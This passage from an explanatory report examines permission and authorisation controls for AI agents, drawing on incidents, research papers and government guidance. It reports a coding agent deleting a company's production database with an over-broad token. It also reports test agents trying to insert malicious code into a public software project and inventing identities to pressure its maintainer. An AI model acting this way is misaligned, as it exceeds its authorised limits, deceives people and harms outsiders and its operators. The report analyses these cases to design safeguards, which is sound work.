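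4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the production volume immediately. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but it also permitted everything else in the account. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers.

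The two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have created a narrower token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", with full administrator powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace and for a single project, which users can limit further to one environment. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

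Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane on environments and projects, but no token on it is limited to particular operations. A live service's domains belong to its production environment, so even the narrowest suitable token would presumably have reached production, where it could also have deleted the production volume.

The API also lacked a rule that Railway applied in its dashboard. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion during that time. Deletions through the API skipped the delay. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

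Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion. According to Crane, Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover deleting a storage volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, though many reports treated this one as a confession.

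Default deny at Railway would have made no difference, because the token explicitly permitted the request. Three other controls could each have prevented the loss: storing the token where the agent couldn't read it, limiting the token to domain operations, and delaying the deletion.

The damage was smaller than Crane first feared. He believed the backups had disappeared with the volume, and he restored a three-month-old copy. His customers spent that Saturday without their recent bookings while he helped reconstruct them from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, cites both Crane and Railway as saying so.

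Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab also says that an agent cannot "go rogue" there, which seems too strong because an agent can still misuse one of those tools. An agent that finds an old token on disk can also bypass the MCP server and call the API directly, as the agent in this case did.

### Open internet access in a security test

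The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what the most capable models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

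Some agents used their internet access to act against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

These are the numbers of runs and unsanctioned actions. The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and it agrees with AISI's totals:

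| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The 19 actions were not 19 separate incidents. AISI says that most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

AISI had intended the internet access for downloading tools, but it allowed much more, as the PocketOS token did. No agent broke out of its test environment. Two other gaps contributed. AISI had not told the agents to limit their internet use, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It had also accepted the risk of open access when models were less capable, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

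AISI also found that in some runs, an incorrect prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed.

According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring of its tests, and changed how it designs them. Limiting internet access to what a test needs takes some care. A list of approved websites would probably include GitHub because it hosts many tools, but the agent also submitted its malicious code there. The rules would have to let agents download from GitHub but not post to it.

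### When a restriction has no translation

In both incidents, the permission allowed more than someone intended. Intended limits can also be lost between two computer systems, even if the original rule is exactly right. Wei and Xiong prove a result about this as part of AGAC.

A set of rules R has two parts: the effects it permits, and the restrictions on them, such as conditions and time limits. Write ⟦R⟧ for the effects that R actually allows, meaning the permitted effects that satisfy every restriction. Now suppose another system needs the rules in its own vocabulary. The translation τ(R) keeps every permission and every restriction that the other system can express, but omits the restrictions it cannot. Then

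**⟦R⟧ ⊆ ⟦τ(R)⟧**

If a translation omits some restrictions, the translated rules still allow everything the original rules did, because an effect that satisfies all the restrictions also satisfies the remaining ones. The translated rules also allow any effect that only the omitted restrictions excluded.

Take the bank whose tokens can limit the amount of a payment but not its recipient:

| Payment | Company's rules | Bank's token |
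|---|---|---|
| $2,400 to the supplier's account on file | Allowed | Allowed |
| $2,400 to an attacker's account | Refused | Allowed |
| $9,000 to the supplier's account on file | Refused | Refused |

If the rules omit a permission, the set of allowed actions shrinks, and somebody soon notices because legitimate payments start to fail. An omitted restriction leaves extra actions allowed, which causes no such trouble until an attacker uses them.

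If a request has to pass two enforcement points, only effects that both allow can happen. Suppose the company's gateway applies rules R₁, and the bank applies a translation of R₂. The effects that can get through are

**⟦R₁⟧ ∩ ⟦τ(R₂)⟧**

A gateway that checks account numbers will stop the diverted payment even though the bank would accept it. The missing restriction becomes dangerous if the agent can reach the bank without going through the gateway.

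The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but engineers can use it to test at each boundary whether every restriction still means the same on the other side. To make this test easier, Wei and Xiong propose that messages carry four extra fields: a label describing the data's sensitivity and origin, a digest of the rules that apply, the version of the grant, and a sequence number. The digest is a short code computed from the rules, so the receiving system can detect a missing rule. Neither MCP nor A2A defines these fields.

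A company could also refuse to send a grant to any system that cannot express all of the grant's restrictions. Doing this with the bank would stop every payment, so the company would more likely keep the recipient check in its own gateway and make sure that nothing bypasses it.

### Proving properties of an unfinished policy

Sometimes a company knows that its rules are incomplete because it has not yet made a decision. Existing tools such as Margrave and Zelkova, which AWS uses, check complete policies. If three decisions are pending and each has three possible outcomes, an administrator would have to check 27 completed policies.

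*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a property holds however any pending decisions turn out. The paper is about access control in general, not AI agents. Its main example is a conference that has not yet chosen a chair from Alice, Bob and Carol. All three have submitted papers, and nobody may review their own.

Let P be the current set of rules, and write P ⊢ A if fact A follows from them. To prove that φ will guarantee ψ in every future version of the policy, add φ to the rules as a temporary assumption and try to derive ψ:

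**P ∪ {φ} ⊢ ψ**

A single derivation holds for infinitely many future policies, because any later policy that includes P and establishes φ will contain everything the derivation used. Adding rules cannot invalidate the derivation.

If the policy limits the choice of conference chair to Alice, Bob and Carol, an administrator can assume each of them is the chair in turn and check that they still may not review their own paper. If all three checks succeed, the restriction will hold whoever becomes chair. If Dave later becomes a candidate, the administrator needs to run only one more check.

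Gheorghiu writes a pending choice between φ and ψ as φ ⊕ ψ. A policy P supports this choice if, for every extension Q of P and every basic fact A,

**if A follows from φ in Q, and A follows from ψ in Q, then Q ⊢ A**

Anything that would follow from both outcomes already follows from the policy. For example, a company that hasn't decided which of two agents will approve emergency orders could still prove that every such order will go to an auditor, if the rules for each agent require it.

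Bans are harder to handle because, even if no rule lets Alice review her own paper today, somebody could add one tomorrow. Gheorghiu therefore treats a ban on φ as a guarantee that adding φ would corrupt the policy, meaning that every fact would follow from the policy, including permission for every request. An administrator can still add φ, so somebody has to test each new version for corruption before using it. Otherwise, an enforcement point could run a corrupt policy and allow everything.

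The method assumes that people only add rules. But companies also withdraw permissions and agents use up budgets, and either can invalidate a fact that a proof relied on. Gheorghiu suggests a different logic for single-use tokens and quotas, and leaves that and a working prototype to future research. The method also covers only uncertainty that somebody has noticed. For example, it can prove things about an undecided approver, but it won't reveal that the policy omits credit accounts.

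### Letting a model write the missing rules

A language model can derive rules from the task, including rules for situations that no administrator foresaw. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that do this. Conseca derives a policy from context that its designers have marked as trusted. DRIFT predicts which tools the agent will call, in what order and with what limits on the arguments, and can revise these predictions during the task.

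Suppose Dana asks the purchasing agent to get quotes for paper, and a supplier replies that it now gives quotes only through a form on its website. If the policy was based only on Dana's request and the company's own records, it may have no rule for using the form, and the agent then has to stop. A system that can revise its rules could add one, but it would be doing so because of a message from outside the company. DRIFT tries to isolate planted instructions for this reason, but it is still hard to tell a supplier's honest change of procedure from a trick, since both arrive as outside text.

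Rules derived by a model can be too narrow or too wide. Noyan's classifier often made them too narrow, while Progent's policy model rarely made them too wide, even when nobody reviewed its proposals. The tests were too different for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that models can write restrictive rules fairly well and that these rules will regularly block legitimate actions.

Another system, Task Shield, checks whether each call contributes to the user's task. This helps to catch planted instructions, but a call can contribute to the task without being permitted. For example, uploading the company's purchase history to a price-comparison service would help to find cheaper paper, but the company might object.

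### Predicting what the user would allow

A system can also use a user's earlier choices to fill gaps in the rules. Zhou and Zhang describe research on predicting which data a person would be willing to share in a given situation. They also describe Janus, which first applies the user's standing rules, then passes any call those rules did not approve to an assistant that can consult the user.

Such predictions work best for requests that resemble earlier ones. If Dana has approved 20 messages to paper suppliers, she will probably approve the next one, but those approvals are weak evidence of whether she would open a credit account. Predictions are therefore least reliable for new kinds of action, where the rules are also most likely to have gaps. Even a correct prediction establishes only what Dana would choose, and she may not have the authority to take on credit for the company.

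Some systems let users write reusable rules that allow an action, deny it or make the agent ask first, depending on the action's consequences. Dana could tell the agent always to ask before it commits the company to a debt. This rule would apply to the credit account even though Dana had never heard of the tool that opens it, as long as the system recognised that opening the account could create a debt. Rules about consequences should therefore leave fewer gaps than rules about named tools, but they need accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

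### Asking a person

When no rule gives a clear answer, the system can ask a person. How often it asks depends heavily on the design. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo. In MiniScope's Gmail simulation, 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt, so someone who made 40 requests a day would see between 7 and 24 prompts.

Reducing the number of prompts is not enough if people don't understand the ones that remain. Wei and Xiong point to research on phone permissions, where users failed to understand prompts well before they stopped paying attention to them. They recommend reporting the number of approvals per completed task together with how often users misunderstand them. A prompt should also show the consequence of an action and any less intrusive alternative. Most people would learn very little from a request to run `volumeDelete` on a string of letters and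 numbers, but they would be more likely to stop if asked whether to delete the production database.

The agent must not be able to answer the question itself. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet this standard, because an agent that can call the API can usually supply the name too. Email approval would meet it only if the agent could not access the inbox.

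An approval step also gives the agent somebody to persuade. In the AISI incident, the software maintainer was in effect an approver, and the agent invented people to put pressure on the maintainer. Human review worked, but AISI says that in several cases it succeeded only narrowly and depended on people's vigilance. An approver who sees only the agent's own description of an order has little to check it against, so the company can help by showing the approver the relevant facts from its own records.

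For some actions, a delay is better than a prompt. Railway's 48-hour wait needs the user's attention only if something has gone wrong, and by then the user has seen the consequence instead of having to imagine it. This works for deletions, and a company could hold certain payments in the same way.

### Authorisation or alignment

Wei and Xiong argue that authorisation, not model alignment, should be the "control plane for agentic AI", by which they mean the layer that governs what agents can do. AISI (2026), in a follow-up to its incident report, describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

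There is good evidence that alignment alone is not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's flagship model when it deleted PocketOS's database despite written instructions to be careful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the later incident by recreating AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in models from several developers.

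A model may recognise that an action is harmful when asked, and then take the action anyway while working on a task. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to fill gaps in the rules by trusting the model's judgment. AISI concludes that its test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

But AISI's figures also suggest that the model matters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. If access alone determined the outcome, the rates should have been more alike. The comparison is rough, because some of the prompts were faulty and a weaker model may have taken no unsanctioned actions only because it lacked the skill.

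Authorisation also cannot make an agent choose well among the actions it is allowed to take. The purchasing agent is allowed to cancel open orders, so it could cancel all of them. It could also spend $6,000 on paper the company doesn't need. Narrower permissions and rules against harmful combinations of permitted steps would prevent some of these mistakes, but somebody has to foresee each mistake before writing a rule to prevent it.

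Wei and Xiong accept much of this in their conclusion, where they say that authorisation does not make behaviour competent or benign and leave that task to alignment. Their slogan is therefore stronger than their argument. The argument does support using authorisation to limit what an agent can do, because an enforcement point applies that limit however the model behaves. The wider the limit, the more depends on alignment. At PocketOS, a token that could only edit domains would have left little to the model's judgment, but the token covered the whole account, so everything the company hosted on Railway depended on that judgment.

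## Who sets the rules within and between organisations

PocketOS and Railway shared control over the deleted data. PocketOS chose which token to create and where to keep it, but only Railway could decide what its tokens permitted and whether a deletion took effect at once. A company's own rules only partly determine the outcome whenever its agent uses another organisation's service or deals with another organisation's agent.

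### Three settings

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments of agents by how much common authority stands over them. They work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote the report for the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which funded it. They describe three settings:

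- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations follow shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace.
- **Open environments:** agents meet without any common authority, and shared standards are voluntary.

For permission rules, the differences are roughly these:

| Who can… | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
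|---|---|---|---|
| Assign roles | The organisation, to every agent | Each organisation, to its own agents, within the shared rules | Each organisation, to its own agents |
| Refuse an action | The organisation, anywhere in the system | Each organisation, at its own systems; a marketplace, for requests that pass through it | Each organisation, at its own systems |
| Revoke access | The organisation, for every agent | Each organisation, for its own agents and systems; a marketplace can also suspend a participant | Each organisation, for its own agents and systems, but a blocked outsider may return under a new identity |
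| Investigate | The organisation, from its own logs | Each organisation, from its own logs and any that the rules oblige others to share | Each organisation, from its own logs, perhaps without learning who ran the other agent |

An "organisation" here can be a department or a team. If finance and purchasing each run their own agents and neither can overrule the other, they need shared rules even though they belong to the same company.

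A company can also move from one setting to another without noticing. If a supplier's salesperson starts using an agent to answer email, the company's purchasing agent is then negotiating with an agent that the company does not govern, even though the company has changed nothing. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can force the other side to disclose that it is using an agent.

### When one organisation is in charge

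The company governs all three of its purchasing agents, so it can apply every control described so far, but it can still fail to do so. One such failure in the report involves agents that start other agents. Suppose one purchasing agent starts five research agents to compare paper suppliers, and an administrator then shuts down that purchasing agent. Unless the shutdown also applies to the research agents, they keep running with nobody in charge of them.

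Reid and colleagues propose three controls. Shutting down an agent should also shut down the agents it started, every agent should have a maximum lifespan, and the platform should cap how many agents can run and how much they can consume. The first control works well for helpers that serve only one agent. A shared specialist, such as the supplier checker in the earlier delegation example, should keep running if another agent still authorises it.

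The company can also overestimate its human reviewers, who may approve orders by reflex when there are too many. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and testing reviewers with planted errors. For example, the company could add ten orders with the wrong account number to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

### A purchase between two companies

Suppose the company's paper supplier deploys a sales agent. The supplier's policy lets this agent accept orders of up to $5,000 and give discounts of up to 10%. A sales manager has to approve larger orders, and larger discounts are forbidden. The purchasing agent can still place orders of up to $6,000. A deal needs permission from both sides:

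| Proposed deal | Company's policy | Supplier's policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 order, 5% discount | Allow | Allow | The order goes ahead |
| $5,500 order, no discount | Allow | Ask the sales manager | The order waits |
| $4,000 order, 20% discount | Allow | Refuse | No order |
| $7,000 order, no discount | Refuse | Ask the sales manager | No order |

Neither company can read the other's policy or inspect its agent. If the supplier forgot to enforce its limit on discounts, its sales agent could promise a 20% discount, and the buyer would have no way to know that the agent had exceeded its authority. The supplier might then disown the deal. A delegation credential could state the sales agent's limits, but only if the supplier issues one. The two companies could also agree in advance that each will honour whatever its agent signs, which gives each a strong reason to enforce its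 own limits.

Arrangements like this are close to existing practice. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

The two companies also need to agree on what their words mean. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of data fields that two organisations can interpret differently. The purchasing company might mark an order as "authorised" once its approval agent has approved it, while the supplier uses the word to mean that the customer's account is in good credit. Software that checks the format of messages would accept both. The proposed remedy is a shared vocabulary in the agreement and joint tests in which the companies' agents deal with each other before any real money is involved.

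### An order above the new limit

The report's example of an unsanctioned transaction runs as follows:

1. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware.
2. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent in an online marketplace for several days.
3. During that time, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's access system.
4. The agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

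Inside one company, an administrator could cancel the order. On a marketplace, the seller may already have shipped the goods or hired its own subcontractors, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

Reid and colleagues propose that the agent confirm its authority immediately before it commits. They also propose that both agents first exchange a structured statement of the terms, that a person review large purchases, and that the marketplace provide a cooling-off period. The buyer can introduce the authority check and the human review without the seller. The cooling-off period needs the seller's consent, and the seller must hold the stock while the buyer can still withdraw. But it is the only one of these controls that helps if the buyer notices a mistake after the deal has closed.

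### Two logs that disagree

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 50 boxes of paper and 500 arrive. The company's log shows an order for 50 and the supplier's log shows one for 500. Each company can search all its own records and still not find where the number changed.

Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. To fix it, they propose a shared identity system that links every agent to a principal the other side can verify, a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a signature from each company on its own agents' records. As with A2A's signed cards, a signature does not show that the contents are true, so the supplier could sign an entry for 500 boxes that its agent had misread. If both agents had signed the same statement of terms before the order, the mismatch would have appeared while it was still easy to fix.

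All of this assumes that both sides want to find the mistake, but some failures benefit the companies involved and harm outsiders. For example, several sellers' pricing agents might each learn that rivals match every price cut, and all settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, though these algorithms were not language models. Each seller has permission to set its own prices and little reason to restrict itself, so the marketplace has to impose the rule. It also has to monitor prices across all the sellers, because no single seller's log would show the pattern.

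### No common authority

An agent that looks for suppliers on the open web may meet agents whose owners it cannot identify. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but an agent that somebody runs on their own computer has no comparable issuer. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Blocking a dishonest agent achieves little if its owner can register another, and ten good reviews may all come from the same person.

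The technical standards for verifiable identities already exist, but there is no issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare this to website encryption before Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. But such a certificate only shows who controls a website, not whether they are honest. An identity system for agents would likewise make bad conduct traceable without preventing it.

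Revoking credentials is a harder problem. Without a central provider, an issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems get around this by issuing credentials that expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

An AI assistant can act across an organisational boundary without anyone's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, discussed an incident that ABC News had reported on 10 August. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permits. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had no authority over another customer's place in the queue, so they could not have delegated that authority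 to the assistant. With a suitable rule, the booking system could have refused both changes, whoever requested them.

An organisation that cannot govern outsiders can still decide how far its own agents engage with them. Reid and colleagues recommend a written policy on which counterparties an agent may deal with, how much may be at stake, what verification the agent needs and when it should withdraw. The company might let the purchasing agent ask any supplier for a price, but order only from suppliers that an employee has checked and registered. It would sometimes miss a cheaper offer while waiting for that check.

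### What six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance concentrates on what an organisation can do with its own agents.

One of its scenarios closely resembles the purchasing company. An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because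 every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

The guidance contains a remedy for each weakness in this story:

| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Broad access | Give each agent the minimum its task needs, and issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
| One review at deployment | Verify identity and authorisation for every request, through a central policy decision point |
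| Trust between agents | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and authenticate every call between agents |
| Misleading logs | Keep unified logs that agents cannot write to, and compare them with what agents report |

These remedies depend on each other. If the policy had still allowed the procurement agent to approve any payment, the attacker's fraudulent requests would have passed a check on every request. Per-request checks matter most when permissions change. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on authorisation decisions stored since start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check.

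The agencies want organisations' policies to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Agents must not change their own privileges, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

The advice is sensible, but some of it is hard to apply. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out the payments agent, yet much of the document is about controlling agents that can take high-impact actions.

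The agencies also suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. Like majority voting, this check is weaker when agents make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that uses joint approval should at least use different models and show the approvers different evidence.

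### NIST's identity project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for this project, came out in February and was open for comment until 2 April. The project would cover identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users they act for, logging their actions, and tracking where their data and instructions came from.

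The paper mostly raises questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions, which is also why fixed roles don't fit agents well. Another is how the system should determine whether an agent may give a user a summary of ten files when the user may see each file, but the files together reveal something the user should not know.

Booth and colleagues list standards that could form part of an answer, including OAuth, MCP and SCIM. SCIM is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, so it could help a company revoke an agent's access everywhere at once. The planned result is a practice guide based on working examples that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would build from commercial products.

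The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources. It may therefore help the company manage its three purchasing agents, but it won't determine how they should treat an unknown supplier's agent.

By November 2026, the project had collected feedback and published supporting material but no practice guide. In the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026), one of the concept paper's authors, reported more than 600 formal responses and said the demonstration project was planned. The project's website, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and was still inviting feedback. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the website now uses where the concept paper wrote "AI".) In a post based on the comments, NIST said that many of the problems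 with agents' identities have troubled identity management for decades.

A separate NIST request for information about agent security drew similar proposals from industry. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others wanted agents to have unique verifiable credentials, limited authorisation and very fast revocation. Some of these companies would profit if their proposals were adopted. Okta sells identity software, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domain names. The companies' agreement on the basic requirements is still useful because they sell quite different products.

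### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, mentions NIST's work, US government procurement requirements and the EU AI Act together as signs that regulation of agents is accelerating. Their legal force differs a great deal:

| Source | Force |
|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary |
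| NIST's concept paper | Voluntary, and a draft |
| US guidance to banks on model risk | Supervisory guidance, which leaves out agents |
| US government procurement requirements | Binding on suppliers whose contracts include them |
| EU AI Act | Law, binding on the organisations and systems it covers |
| A contract or a marketplace's terms | Binding on those who accept them |

Voluntary guidance can become binding through a contract. For example, the purchasing company could require its suppliers to check their agents' authority at every request, as the six agencies recommend.

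In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, three US banking regulators, issued SR 26-2, which is guidance for banks on managing the risk that a model gives wrong results or that staff misuse it. Joshi and colleagues report that footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI. Under the guidance, institutions remain responsible for systems the guidance does not cover, so a bank that deploys a payments agent is still responsible for managing it but gets no specific instructions from this document.

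The gap matters because an agent's authority can grow gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that deploy an agent to support human decisions, then relax its confirmation requirements and raise its limits one step at a time. No single change looks important, so the agent can eventually take high-risk actions without anyone having decided to give it that much authority. Meanwhile, the firm still governs it as a cautious trial.

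Standards also tend to state an aim without specifying how to achieve it. Under AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, organisations must "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but each organisation has to turn that aim into rules its software can enforce.

### What organisations report doing

A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that companies are extending agents' authority faster than their ability to check it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported these results in October:

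| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| They let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| They deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |

The 70% figure would include a company that had stopped requiring approval for small refunds but still required it for every payment, so it does not show that 70% of organisations let agents act freely. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative, because the same people were much less confident when asked a more specific question. A company in the lower group might be unable to use its own records to settle a dispute with a supplier over 50 or 500 boxes.

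These are respondents' own assessments, which nobody checked against the companies' systems. In reporting the findings, Zorz does not say who ran the survey, which countries it covered or how it recruited people. Raghu Nandakumara, the expert who interprets the results, is a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems. Illumio therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need tighter limits.

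The respondents also had to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicit rules on what an agent may do, which came last behind instructions built into the AI, external containment and human oversight. This suggests that many companies treat such rules as secondary, although those that chose two other controls might still have them.

According to Nandakumara, nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so companies postpone limits until they understand it better, and then never set them. The survey, as Zorz reports it, did not test this explanation. But the explanation fits Microsoft's example of the "Reader" agent, whose role nobody redesigned as its job grew.
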